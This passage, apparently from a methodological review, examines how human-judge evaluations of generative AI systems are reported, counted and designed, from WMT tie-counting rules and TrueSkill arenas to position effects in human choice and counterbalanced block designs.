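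The coding was imperfect. The language model matched the human coders on response format only 34% of the time, so Mei and colleagues used its answers only for questions where accuracy was above 75%, and their main percentages come from the hand-coded papers. The human coders were more reliable, but the paper gives two different figures for how often they agreed on yes-or-no questions. The methods section gives 81%, with a kappa of 0.51 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while a later paragraph, which Mei and colleagues offer as a model of good reporting, gives 73%, with a kappa of 0.54. Neither version would change the conclusion that reporting is poor, but small differences between the rates in the table shouldn't be taken too seriously.

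The audit also found a shift away from human judges. The share of long-form papers that included a human evaluation, calculated from its counts, was about 61% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Half of the hand-coded papers used AI judges, and researchers increasingly use human verdicts to test whether AI judges are accurate. That makes the quality of human verdicts more important, because errors in them can lead researchers to trust a bad AI judge. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among studies that used human verdicts this way.

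### Earlier reviews of image and video studies

Bylinskii, Herman and colleagues had raised similar concerns several years earlier in *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision* (2022). They noted that online platforms had made it very easy to ask a crowd which of two images is better, and that papers increasingly used the answers as evidence for a new method. They argued that studies run hastily, as an afterthought, produce uninformative and potentially misleading conclusions. They also thought researchers were missing the main benefit of user research, which is finding out what people need while a project can still change direction.

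This argument covers what researchers ask as well as how they report it. A team that adds a poll just before a deadline can describe it fully and still have asked the wrong question. For example, if a tool is meant to help designers edit posters, a vote on which finished poster looks best doesn't test whether the tool makes editing easier.

In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation. Many of the papers relied entirely on automatic scores, and many others described their human evaluations too poorly for anyone to repeat them. Ioannou and Maddock (2024), in *Evaluation in Neural Style Transfer*, found no consensus on how to evaluate systems that repaint an image in another style. In *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues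 (2024) identified reliability and reproducibility problems in video studies and proposed a standard procedure that includes annotator training. These reviews show that image and video studies share the problems found in text studies. But they predate most of the image and video studies discussed here, so they can't show how well researchers report such studies now.

### What a missing detail implies

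A missing detail makes a result harder or impossible to check, but it doesn't make the result false. The omission matters less when the effect is large. D2-Align's lead on detail preservation would be convincing even with 100 verdicts, but its lead on colour might not be. Researchers may also leave details out for innocent reasons, such as page limits. Mei and colleagues found that 20% of papers described their human evaluation only in the appendix, and they argue that the essentials fit in a single paragraph.

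A detailed report doesn't necessarily mean a sound study, either. Kim and colleagues disclosed that all participants saw the images in the same order. Their study would have looked more careful if they had written only that they "randomised" the images. Readers could find the mismatch in Wang and colleagues' paper only by checking the appendix, and only because the researchers had published a breakdown. Anyone who marks studies down for visible flaws alone will therefore favour the ones that disclose least.

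Surveys of reporting measure how much researchers disclose. To learn whether poorly reported results are also less accurate, researchers would have to repeat a sample of both well and poorly reported studies and compare how often each group's results replicate.

### The minimum for reading a best-of-K table

Some items on a general checklist, such as payment, matter for ethics or recruitment but don't change how to read a percentage. Others that the general checklist lacks are essential for this format. To interpret a best-of-K table, a reader needs at least:

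- The names of all K systems, and which of them are variants of the same model.
- The number of prompts, how the researchers chose them, and whether every system had a single attempt at each.
- The exact question for each dimension and the permitted answers. If judges could answer "tie" or "none", or pick several candidates, the reader also needs to know how the researchers counted those answers.
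- The number of judges, who they were, how many blocks each one judged, and how many the researchers excluded and why.
- Whether the researchers hid the systems' names, and whether they reshuffled the candidates for each judge.
- The number of votes for every system on every dimension, including the losers. From these a reader can calculate the winner's lead, the possible range of its pairwise win rates and a rough margin of error.

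Researchers can report much of this by publishing the raw votes, with one row per vote recording the judge, the prompt, the position of each candidate and the choice. Others could then test for position bias, measure agreement and check whether a few prompts or judges produced the result.

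## What translation contests and public arenas show about counting rules

Anyone who has a study's raw votes can count them again, and a different counting rule may produce a different winner. Suppose judges rank three systems, A, B and C, from best to worst. In 40% of judgments the order is A, B, C, in 35% it is B, C, A, and in 25% it is C, B, A. Three rules from voting theory give these results:

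| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 40% | 35% | 25% | A |
| Condorcet (pairwise majorities) | Loses to B and C, 40–60 each | Beats A 60–40 and C 75–25 | Beats A 60–40, loses to B 25–75 | B |
| Borda (points per 100 judgments) | 80 | 135 | 85 | B |

Plurality counts only first places, so every first-choice share is a plurality score. A leads under plurality because the judges who rank it last split their first places between B and C. A Condorcet winner beats every rival in a pairwise majority vote, as B does here. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it, so dividing its points by the maximum possible gives its pooled pairwise win rate. A scored 80 of a possible 200 points, so it won 40% of its comparisons, compared with 67.5% for B and 42.5% for C.

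So A leads on first choices but loses both pairings and comes last on the Borda count. A study that collected only first choices would have had the data for the first row but not for the other two.

### Ties in the 2010 translation contest

The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) has run an annual contest for translation systems since 2006. *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) recounts the votes from 2010, mainly for English-to-Czech. Judges saw a sentence, a human translation of it and five candidate translations, and ranked the candidates from 1 to 5, with ties allowed. To catch careless judges, the organisers also entered the human translation as if it were another system.

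WMT's official score was the percentage of pairwise comparisons in which judges ranked a system at least as high as its rival ("≥ others"). Bojar and colleagues point out that readers could easily misread the official description as the percentage of blocks in which a system did at least as well as all four rivals ("≥ all in block"). Both scores have a strict version that counts only outright wins. The strict block version, "> all in block", is a first-choice share whose denominator includes blocks with a tie for first place.

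The official score resembles a Borda count, and the block score resembles plurality. These are the results for six of the English-to-Czech systems. The second and third columns of figures can be calculated from the first and fourth.

| System | Pairs: ties as wins | Pairs: ties as half-wins | Pairs: ties dropped | Pairs: outright wins only | Blocks: best or joint best | Blocks: sole best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
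| ONLINEB | 70.4% | 59.8% | 62.4% | 49.1% | 37.5% | 15.6% |
| CU-BOJAR | 65.6% | 55.3% | 56.7% | 45.0% | 32.3% | 13.6% |
| UEDIN | 62.2% | 50.9% | 51.2% | 39.6% | 28.1% | 10.6% |
| PC-TRANS | 62.1% | 55.8% | 56.6% | 49.4% | 32.5% | 18.7% |
| CU-TECTO | 60.1% | 52.1% | 52.5% | 44.1% | 30.7% | 19.0% |
| EUROTRANS | 54.0% | 46.7% | 46.1% | 39.3% | 23.4% | 13.3% |

CU-BOJAR and PC-TRANS were about level, and the rule for counting ties decided which came out ahead. CU-BOJAR led by 65.6% to 62.1% when ties counted as wins and trailed by 45.0% to 49.4% when they did not, because it tied in 20.6% of its comparisons and PC-TRANS in only 12.7%. If each tie counts as half a win, PC-TRANS leads by about half a percentage point. If ties are left out altogether, CU-BOJAR leads by a tenth of a point.

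PC-TRANS was a commercial product that its makers had tuned by hand over many years, and its translations differed more from those of the other systems. CU-BOJAR, like several other entries, used the Moses toolkit. Bojar and colleagues suspected that similar systems gain from a rule that rewards ties. Two identical systems should always tie, so against each other, each would score 100% if ties count as wins and 0% if only outright wins count. Near-copies can therefore gain under one rule and lose under the other, whereas in a first-choice vote they split the votes.

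Bojar and colleagues recommend dropping ties and dividing wins by wins plus losses. This avoids rewarding a system for resembling its competitors, but it can exaggerate small differences. A system with two wins, one loss and 97 ties would score 67%.

Of the 1,395 English-to-Czech blocks, 409 (29%) had no sole winner. If the judges had been forced to choose, each of these blocks would have had one, and the resulting table would not have shown that judges considered the best candidates equal. Judges who are allowed to declare ties don't always do so. PC-TRANS and CU-BOJAR once produced the same Czech sentence, and one judge ranked the two copies second and fifth in one block, and fifth and fourth in another.

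CU-TECTO's rank changes the most in the table, from fifth of six on the official score to first on sole wins, with 19.0% to ONLINEB's 15.6%.

### The effect of the other systems in the block

CU-TECTO also did well against CU-BOJAR, the system that finished second. In the 81 blocks they shared, judges preferred CU-TECTO in 37, preferred CU-BOJAR in 29 and declared a tie in 15. Yet CU-BOJAR's official score was 5.5 points higher. This is possible because the official score also includes each system's comparisons with every other rival, on other sentences. The 37–29 result could also easily be luck, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 39% of the time if the two systems were equally good.

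Bojar and colleagues tried to settle the matter by having the main developers of the two systems directly compare the translations of the 63 sentences from those blocks, without knowing which system had produced which. Each developer slightly preferred his own system, and they gave the same answer for only 35 sentences. Four more people then judged the same sentences. Three of the six judges favoured CU-BOJAR overall and three favoured CU-TECTO, and all six agreed on only 24% of the sentences.

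WMT drew the five candidates in each block at random, so some systems were compared with stronger candidates than others were. The human translation was the hardest to beat and was the sole winner in 81.3% of the blocks that included it. In the English-to-German contest, systems compared with it more often tended to have lower official scores (correlation −0.43). But the correlation was +0.34 for Spanish-to-English and close to zero overall.

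The direct effect on the official score was probably small. In English-to-German, systems were compared with the human translation in roughly 20% to 25% of their blocks. If that share rises by five percentage points, a near-certain loss to the human translation replaces a comparison with an ordinary rival about once in every 80 comparisons, which lowers a typical system's score by less than one point. That is enough to reverse the order of UEDIN and PC-TRANS, which were 0.1 points apart, but it can't explain much of a ranking whose scores ran from below 30% to above 70%.

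First-choice shares are more sensitive to a strong rival than the official score is, because a system that loses to that rival cannot win the block, however well it does against the other three. Bojar and colleagues count the official score's lower sensitivity as an advantage, along with its larger number of data points. However, judges would work much faster if they only had to mark the best candidate, which is all that first-choice shares require.

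When both ways of counting rewarded ties, they ranked the systems in very similar orders across all eight language pairs, even among the weaker systems. In the table, ONLINEB is first and EUROTRANS last under both, and only the order in between changes. The choice of rule therefore matters most when systems score close together, and many papers that introduce a new system report such close results.

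### Looking for the most consistent order

Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, objected to all of these formulas because each averages a system's results over whichever rivals it happened to meet. In his invented example, every judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to D. B meets A three times and C and D once each, so it wins two of five comparisons, or 40%. C meets A and B once each and D twice, so it wins two of four, or 50%, and finishes above B even though every judge prefers B.

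He proposed using the pairwise majorities directly. For each pair of systems, his program subtracts the smaller number of wins from the larger. If X beat Y by 12 to 9, any ranking that puts Y above X goes against three net votes. The program then searches for the ranking that goes against the fewest net votes in total. This is the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is very hard to solve in general, but the program took only a few minutes on the WMT data.

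Lopez applied this to 25 tasks from 2010 and 2011, with about 187,000 pairwise comparisons in total. A ranking can agree with every majority only if there are no cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Nine tasks had no cycles, and eight of these were small contests with two to eight entrants. Only one of the other 17 tasks had no cycles.

| Ranking method | Net votes violated, all 25 tasks |
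|---|---|
| Lopez's search | 396 |
| Wins ÷ (wins + losses) | 979 |
| Official score, ties as wins | 1,140 |
| Outright wins ÷ all comparisons | 1,215 |

The first figure had to be the lowest because the search minimises this total. Comparing the other three is fairer. Of those, dropping ties did best, but Lopez considered the improvement too small to justify recommending it.

In the 2011 English-to-Czech task, CU-MARECEK beat all nine rivals in pairwise votes, which made it the Condorcet winner, but it ranked third under both the official score and the score that drops ties. Another task compared eight versions of an Urdu-to-English system, each tuned to a different automatic measure of translation quality. Ranking them by outright wins contradicted 103 net votes, while the best possible ranking contradicted six. These closely related systems probably tied often, which would make a score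 that penalises ties especially unreliable.

The cycles may not show the strong inconsistency in the data that Lopez saw in them. In the worst case, French-to-English in 2010, even the best ranking went against the majority in 24 of 276 pairs, but never by more than six net votes. With an average of about 28 comparisons per pair, margins that small often arise by chance between equally good systems. Some of the cycles might disappear with more votes.

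### Why the records cannot pick the right rule

In these recounts, reasonable rules produced different results from the same real votes. The recounts cannot show which rule is right, because there is no independent record of which system was best. Lopez faced this problem when he chose how to weight the pairs. He suggests that short sentences might deserve more weight, since judges agree on them more often, but he saw no way to test whether that would improve the ranking.

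An outside measure of usefulness might help in choosing a counting rule, though it would favour whichever rule matched that use. Bojar and colleagues had people read short machine-translated texts and answer three yes-or-no questions about each one. CU-TECTO scored highest, although it had finished fourth among the tested systems in WMT's ranking. Because the quiz used different texts from WMT's, a small group then ranked translations of the quiz texts by WMT's method, and CU-TECTO was again among the lowest. Judges apparently did not prefer the translations that helped readers most, and no method of counting their preferences would have shown this.

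### From rankings to ratings

In 2014 WMT began scoring systems with TrueSkill, a rating method Microsoft had developed to match players in online games. In 2017 it replaced relative ranking with direct assessment, in which a judge scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100, so the score doesn't depend on which competing translations appear in the same block.

TrueSkill gives each system an estimated ability μ and an uncertainty σ. It assumes a system's performance in each comparison varies around its ability with normal noise of size β, much as in Thurstone's model. A win raises μ and a loss lowers it, and the change is larger if the result was surprising or the system's rating was uncertain. A win over a strong rival therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, which partly corrects for luck in which rivals a system faced in WMT's blocks.

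The E2E challenge, a contest for systems that turn a restaurant's details into a short description, used TrueSkill to rank 21 systems. Crowd workers ranked five outputs at a time, and the organisers split each ranking into ten pairwise results, so 2,979 rankings for overall quality became 29,790 comparisons. The organisers ran TrueSkill 200 times on random samples of these and grouped systems whose range of ranks overlapped. One system was clearly first, but the second group contained 13 systems. A strict order from 1 to 21 would have implied differences that the votes couldn't support.

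Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *K-Sort Arena*, brought a similar method to a public website for image and video generators. Visitors see four anonymous outputs for the same prompt and either pick the best or rank all four. The website updates the ability of system i after a ranking with this formula:

new μ_i = μ_i + σ_i² × [sum over rivals q that i beat of V((μ_i − μ_q) ÷ c_iq) ÷ c_iq − sum over rivals q that beat i of V((μ_q − μ_i) ÷ c_iq) ÷ c_iq]

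Here V(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x divided by the area under the curve to the left of x, and c_iq² is the sum of σ² and β² for both systems. V is large when a result is unexpected, so upsets change the ratings most.

Suppose four new systems start with TrueSkill's usual values, μ = 25, σ = 8.33 and β = 4.17. Each win adds 4.2 to a system's μ and each loss subtracts 4.2. The system ranked first has three wins, so its μ rises to 37.6. The second has two wins and a loss and rises to 29.2, the third falls to 20.8, and the last falls to 12.4. A similar formula reduces every system's σ from 8.33 to about 4.05.

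The public leaderboard then applies another counting rule. It sorts systems by μ − 3σ, so a more uncertain rating (a larger σ) lowers a system's score. On the image leaderboard of September 2025, xAI's Aurora had the fourth-highest μ but ranked sixth, because its σ was 0.78 while the two systems that overtook it had 0.66.

### Ten pairs are not ten votes

Both methods treat the pairs in a ranking as independent evidence, although the pairs depend on each other. If a judge ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also rank above C. Ranking five candidates produces ten pairs, which could come out in 1,024 ways if they were independent, but there are only 120 possible rankings without ties. All ten pairs also depend on one judge's reading of one prompt, and four of them depend on the same output from system A.

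If the systems are equally good, A is equally likely to finish anywhere from first to last in a block of five, so it is equally likely to win zero, one, two, three or four of its comparisons. The variance of its number of wins is 2. The number of heads in four independent coin tosses has a variance of 1, so A's four comparisons give only as much information as two independent ones. In general, A's K − 1 comparisons in a block of K are equivalent to 3(K − 1) ÷ (K + 1) independent ones. That is 1.8 in a block of four, and it stays below three however large the block is.

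Ignoring this makes ratings look too certain. The E2E organisers resampled pairs rather than whole rankings, so their ranges of ranks are probably too narrow. The K-Sort formula for uncertainty subtracts a separate amount for each rival. With TrueSkill's usual starting values, a single ranking of five new systems would give each of them a slightly negative variance, which is impossible. Software that uses the formula in blocks of five therefore needs a lower limit on the variance or different starting values.

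### What "16.3 times faster" means

Li and colleagues report that K-Sort Arena reaches a stable ranking 16.3 times faster than Elo, the chess rating system in which the winner takes points from the loser. The figure comes from a simulation without human votes, in which they gave 50 imaginary models a fixed true order and counted the comparisons each method needed to recover it. Elo needed 11,692 comparisons between random pairs, and K-Sort Arena needed 716 rankings of four models each.

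The two counts are in different units. A ranking of four contains six pairs, so K-Sort Arena used 4,296 pairwise results and was 2.7 times more efficient by that measure. Ranking four images also takes a person longer than choosing between two. Li and colleagues estimate that it takes four clicks instead of one, so the advantage would be about fourfold when counted in clicks.

The comparison also changed the block size, the rating method and the way the program chose opponents, all at the same time. K-Sort Arena matches systems of similar strength more often, while still including matchups with few votes. When Li and colleagues changed only the block size, from two to four, the ranking settled about twice as fast. Blocks of six helped little more. Most of the 16.3-fold gain therefore came from the other two changes, which researchers could also use with ordinary pairs.

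Elo was also a weak baseline for K-Sort Arena. It adjusts ratings by a fixed step, so they keep fluctuating even after thousands of votes. Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots, had already switched from Elo updates to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all its votes at once. Comparing K-Sort Arena with this model, which is Luce's rule applied to pairs, would have been more informative.

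A simulation with one true order can test how quickly a method finds that order, but not which of plurality, Condorcet and Borda to choose, because all three would eventually find the same order. In the main tests the stronger model always won. In the noisy version only 5% of results contradicted the true order, whereas the WMT judges disagreed far more often.

### An AI judge tested against its own source

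*K-Sort Eval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to place new generators on the K-Sort leaderboard with few or no new human votes. It starts from stored sets of four outputs that people have already ranked. An AI judge ranks these four together with the new system's output for the same prompt. If the judge's order for the four old outputs disagrees with the human order, the result counts for less. In most trials the new system's rating settled after fewer than 90 prompts.

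In a test on five image generators, the new ratings put all five in the same order as the human leaderboard, and no score differed by more than 0.09 points. Two independent estimates would typically differ by more, around 0.8 points, because the leaderboard ratings have an uncertainty of about 0.7 points and the new ratings have up to 0.75.

The measurements were not independent. Li and colleagues had collected more than 1,800 human rankings of images, which they also describe as 10,800 pairwise comparisons. They discarded rankings that differed too much from the overall leaderboard and used the rest to correct the AI judge. They also tuned the method's settings on one of the five generators, then checked the results against the same leaderboard. Good agreement shows that the method can reproduce the leaderboard, but not that it would predict how people judge a new system. To test that, researchers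 would need to rate new systems with the method before collecting human votes on them.

The filter may also remove real differences of opinion. A judge who prefers an unpopular style, or who sees a rare excellent image from a weak generator, will give a ranking that differs from the leaderboard. Discarding such votes as errors makes judges' tastes look more uniform, and erratic systems more consistent, than they are.

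### Ratings that ignore copies

Rating methods such as Elo and TrueSkill still depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose model X wins on every coding prompt and model Y on every writing prompt. With five prompts of each kind, each model wins half the time. If someone adds 20 copies of one coding prompt, X wins 83% of the time, although neither model has changed. Adding copies of a model can similarly distort ratings by giving extra weight to the rivals that beat it.

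A clone-invariant method gives every copy the same rating as the original and leaves all other ratings unchanged. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) achieves this by treating an evaluation as a game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task. Each model player earns its model's score minus the opponent's. The task player earns the absolute difference between the two scores, so it does best by choosing tasks that separate the models.

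The method looks for an equilibrium, a pattern of choices from which no player can gain by switching to one fixed option. A model's rating is the change in payoff from switching to it, so the best possible rating is zero. Many equilibria can exist, so the method picks one in stages. It first makes the largest gain from any switch as small as possible, fixes the ratings of the options that reach this limit, and repeats this for the rest. Adding a copy of an option creates no new constraint, so the result stays the same.

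Marris and colleagues tested this on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 kinds of task. On data from August 2024, four models with different strengths tied for first place: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Averaging their scores would have ranked them, but the ranking would have depended on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contained.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested a related method by trying to lower one model's rank. They compared 17 language models on 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro also came first, perhaps partly because it preferred its own answers. They then added copies of prompts on which it did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply by 250 copies, but under their method it stayed first even with 500.

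This protection requires a lot of data. Both methods need results for every model on every task or prompt. Chatbot Arena's voters compare only two models at a time, so Marris and colleagues used LiveBench instead. Liu and colleagues collected eight verdicts per prompt for each of 136 pairs of models, about 544,000 in total. Their method can handle tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts, but they expect difficulties beyond that. The guarantee covers only exact copies, although near-copies had a limited effect in their tests. The ratings also depend heavily on a small subset of prompts that separate the strongest models, so errors in the verdicts on those prompts could greatly affect the ratings.

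Ignoring repetition is also not obviously right. If 500 people ask for help with the same kind of email, a clone-invariant method treats their requests as redundant, but a company choosing a chatbot for those people would want to count every request. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar conflict with voting theory, where discounting identical votes would defeat the purpose of an election.

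## Experiments with human judges on order, number of options and response format

Every counting rule takes the votes as given, but a vote can depend on where a candidate appears, what appears beside it and which answers the researchers allow. In the cleanest experiments on order, people choose among several copies of one product, so any pattern in their choices must come from position or chance.

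### Options sampled one after another

In a 2009 experiment, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues gave 142 people two, three, four or five samples of wine and asked at the end for their favourite (*Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*). Participants expected different wines, but each person got the same wine in every glass. About 70% of those who tasted two samples chose the first. The first sample also beat the second and third in every longer sequence. In sequences of four and five, the last sample did well too, but only among people who knew a lot about wine, about 30% of whom chose it. Each sequence length had 32 to 44 participants, so these percentages are rough.

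Mantonakis and colleagues explain both advantages as the result of a running contest. The taster compares each new wine with the current favourite, and the favourite survives about 70% of the time. That assumption alone gives these shares:

| Samples | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% | – | – |
| 3 | 49% | 21% | 30% | – |
| 4 | 34% | 15% | 21% | 30% |

The last wine has to win only one comparison, while the second has to win one and then all the later ones. To fit the data closely, the researchers also assumed that later favourites are harder to displace and that less knowledgeable tasters make fewer comparisons. They added these assumptions after seeing the results, so the model is plausible but still needs testing on new data.

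Tastings of products that really differ give mixed results on which position people favour. *In the real world people prefer their last whisky* covers 136 tastings of seven whiskies each, in which people voted for the last whisky more often than the others. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025) found in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* that the judges of a televised baking contest favoured the first dish in blind tests. In *Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load*, people picked favourites from a sequence of artworks, and a distracting task between artworks weakened the advantage of the early ones.

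These results probably apply to AI-generated speech, music and video, because a judge has to play the clips one at a time even if all the players are on one page. They may also apply to long texts.

### Options seen together

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. The rightmost pair was by far the most popular. No one mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly, so researchers can't detect this bias by interviewing their judges.

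Other displays favour other positions:

| Options | Choices | Left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Four identical pairs of stockings | 52 | 12%, 17%, 31%, 40% |
| Four rows of one product in Japanese supermarkets | 616 | 21%, 23%, 27%, 29% |
| Three attractive faces or paintings | 97 | 27%, 45%, 28% |
| Three unattractive faces or paintings | 96 | 24%, 29%, 47% |

The supermarket counts come from Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*. They repeated a Californian study in which shoppers had taken 71% of items from the middle two of four rows, but found a preference for the right instead. They suspect this is because most shoppers reach with their right hand, since about 90% of Japanese people are right-handed. In an earlier experiment, a blood-pressure cuff on one arm led participants to use the other. Those using their right hand took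 62% of items from the rightmost row, and those using their left took 63% from the leftmost. The hand people reach with is unlikely to matter when judges click on images.

The faces and paintings are a closer match to AI evaluation. Rodway, Schepman and Thoma (2016) got those counts by reanalysing another team's data in *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference*. They argue that people expect the best item to be in the middle, which doesn't help them choose when every item is bad. This doesn't explain why people then favoured the right. They also cite a study that showed nine products in a three-by-three grid on a screen. People were 60% more likely to choose the central product than similar products elsewhere.

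Psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel's review, *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays*, found that the favoured positions are the beginning and end on restaurant menus, the middle in multiple-choice tests, and first place on ballots. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*, she explains this partly by the fact that people read items one at a time even when all are displayed at once. Because the favoured position varies, an evaluator can't assume which one it will be in a two-by-two grid of posters, for example, and correct for it. It is safer to randomise the positions and publish the votes for each position.

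### Order effects when the options differ

When people choose between identical objects, the objects differ only in position, so those experiments probably overstate how much position influences real choices. Elections provide evidence on order effects when the options differ. California draws the letters of the alphabet at random to set the order of names on the ballot, then rotates that order through its 80 assembly districts. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) used this procedure to study 473 candidates in 80 races.

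In general elections, major-party candidates got no detectable benefit from being listed first. In primaries, where party labels don't help voters choose, they gained about two percentage points, enough that it might have changed the winner in up to 12% of races. *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect*, which covers 402 candidates in 76 statewide general-election races, disputes the general-election result. It found a small advantage for the first name with every statistical method the researchers used, and a larger one for less prominent offices.

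Some candidates also gain more than others from being listed first on the ballot. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) examined over 29,000 local elections in California and found that every group of candidates gained, but non-white candidates gained significantly more than white ones. If the same happens with AI outputs, showing each system's output first equally often would not benefit the systems equally.

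In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), people compared two chatbot responses to each prompt. They preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, and most of that gap came from slight preferences. People may favour what they read last, but the researchers note that stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. Randomly assigning the order of the responses would have ruled out the second explanation.

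### Shuffling and counterbalancing

The simplest precaution is to draw a new random order for every display. Four candidates have 24 possible orders, and over thousands of displays each system will appear in each position about equally often. In a small study, the positions can be uneven by chance. In 20 displays, a system will come first five times on average, but there is about a one in 15 chance that it comes first at most once or at least nine times.

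A Latin square prevents this. It is a set of orders in which each system appears exactly once in each position. Here are two for systems A, B, C and D:

| Display | Simple rotation | Balanced neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
| 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
| 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

Simple rotation, which California's ballots use, puts B immediately after A in three of the four displays and never immediately before it. If judges compare each output with the previous one, B will benefit whenever A is poor. The second square balances this by putting each system immediately after each of the others exactly once.

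Each prompt should appear in all four orders, with different judges seeing different orders. Otherwise a system might get the best position on its easiest prompts. Ho and Imai faced a similar problem because California makes only one random draw per election, then rotates the candidates' names through the districts in a fixed sequence. They warn that standard methods give confidence intervals that are too narrow for such data.

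When there are more systems than fit on a screen, researchers can use a balanced incomplete block design, in which every pair of systems meets equally often. With seven systems and blocks of four, these seven blocks are enough:

ABDG, ABEF, ACDF, ACEG, BCDE, BCFG, DEFG

A balanced design for seven systems needs seven blocks of four, whereas showing every possible set of four would take 35. Each system appears in four blocks and meets each rival twice, which avoids the uneven opposition that random blocks caused in the translation contests. The order within each block still needs counterbalancing, and showing each block in four orders brings the total to 28 displays.

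### What randomisation leaves behind

Suppose a fraction b of votes follow position alone, and the other votes would give a system the share s. With balanced positions, each system gets an equal part of the position votes:

expected share = (1 − b) × s + b ÷ K

With b = 0.3 and K = 4, a system with a true share of 50% gets 0.7 × 50% + 7.5% = 42.5%, and a rival with a true share of 20% gets 21.5%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 21, and detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence takes roughly twice as many votes. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a study of AI judges, gives a more extreme example for pairs. If 80% of choices follow position, a 90% preference shows up as 58%.

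The votes for each position give a minimum value for b. If the positions are balanced, votes based on content should be spread evenly over them. Suppose the four positions receive 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of the votes. Content can then account for at most 20% in each position, or 80% in total, so at least 20% of votes followed position. The true figure could be higher, because some judges may favour the first position and others the last, and these preferences partly cancel out. Random clicks are also spread evenly, so they can't be detected from these counts, although they dilute the options' shares of the vote just as position-based votes do.

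Solving the formula for s is risky because it assumes that position matters equally in every block. Judges probably rely on position more when the candidates are close. Suppose no votes follow position in the half of the blocks with an obvious winner, and 60% do in the other half, where the candidates are close. The average b is still 0.3. If a system's true share is 70% in the easy blocks and 30% in the close ones, its overall true share is 50% and its observed share is 48.5%. The formula would correct the observed share to 58.6%, which is further from the true share than the uncorrected figure.

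### Changing the set of options

Consumer researchers have described three ways that adding an option can change the choice between two others. Suppose judges are split between A, a detailed report, and B, a concise one.

In the similarity effect, a new report much like A takes votes mainly from A, as in the clone examples above. In the attraction effect, the new report resembles A but is clearly worse, which makes A more popular. In the compromise effect, the new report is even longer and more detailed than A, so A becomes the moderate choice and gains votes relative to B. All three effects violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The attraction effect can also raise A's share of all votes above its level without the new report, which no random-utility model allows.

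Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) demonstrated the attraction effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, using products such as cars and beers described by a few attributes. The effect has been hard to reproduce in more realistic settings. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Frederick, Lee and Baskin found it when numbers described the options, but generally not when people saw pictures or experienced the options directly. Yang and Lynn (2014) made 91 attempts to produce it and got a reliable effect in only 11. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when people notice that the added option is worse and don't already have a strong preference.

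The attraction effect will probably be weak when people judge AI images or text, because they look at the outputs instead of reading a table of attributes. The similarity effect should carry over better, because it requires only that people who like one output also like its near-copy. A compromise effect seems possible when outputs differ along an obvious scale, such as length.

To test whether the number of options matters in itself, researchers would have people choose from blocks of different sizes made from the same outputs. Sun and Dance (2012), in *When majority voting fails*, did this with short answers written by online workers. For each of four tasks, one translation of a Chinese idiom and three puzzles, they had six answers, one of them correct. Other workers picked the best of two, three or four. The researchers fitted Luce's choice rule to each block size, and those fits imply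 the following win rates for the correct answer against its strongest rival:

| Task | From blocks of 2 | From blocks of 3 | From blocks of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom | 63% | 44% | 66% |
| Measuring water | 33% | 63% | 22% |
| Jelly beans | 52% | 46% | 56% |
| Chickens and eggs | 29% | 40% | 24% |

If Luce's rule held across block sizes, the values in each row would differ only by chance. Sun and Dance could reject that for every task except the last. But in all four tasks, the blocks of two and four roughly agree and the blocks of three stand out, so the differences don't look like an effect of block size. Different groups of workers might explain the pattern better. The test also treats all 1,273 choices as independent, so it overstates the evidence if some workers made many of them.

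No published experiment appears to have done the same with first-choice votes on AI-generated images or long texts. The closest is *Contrastive ESA* (2026), which showed people one, two, three or four machine translations per screen but collected scores instead of picks. The range of scores was the same however many translations were shown, and scoring was more consistent when several appeared together. The researchers recommend three per screen to balance speed, quality and strain on the annotators.

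The mix of systems also affects how much judges agree. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of long AI-written answers, experts agreed less about six systems, several of them close in quality, than about three clearly different ones. Both the number of systems and their similarity changed in that comparison, so it can't show how much each affected agreement.

### Comparing and rating

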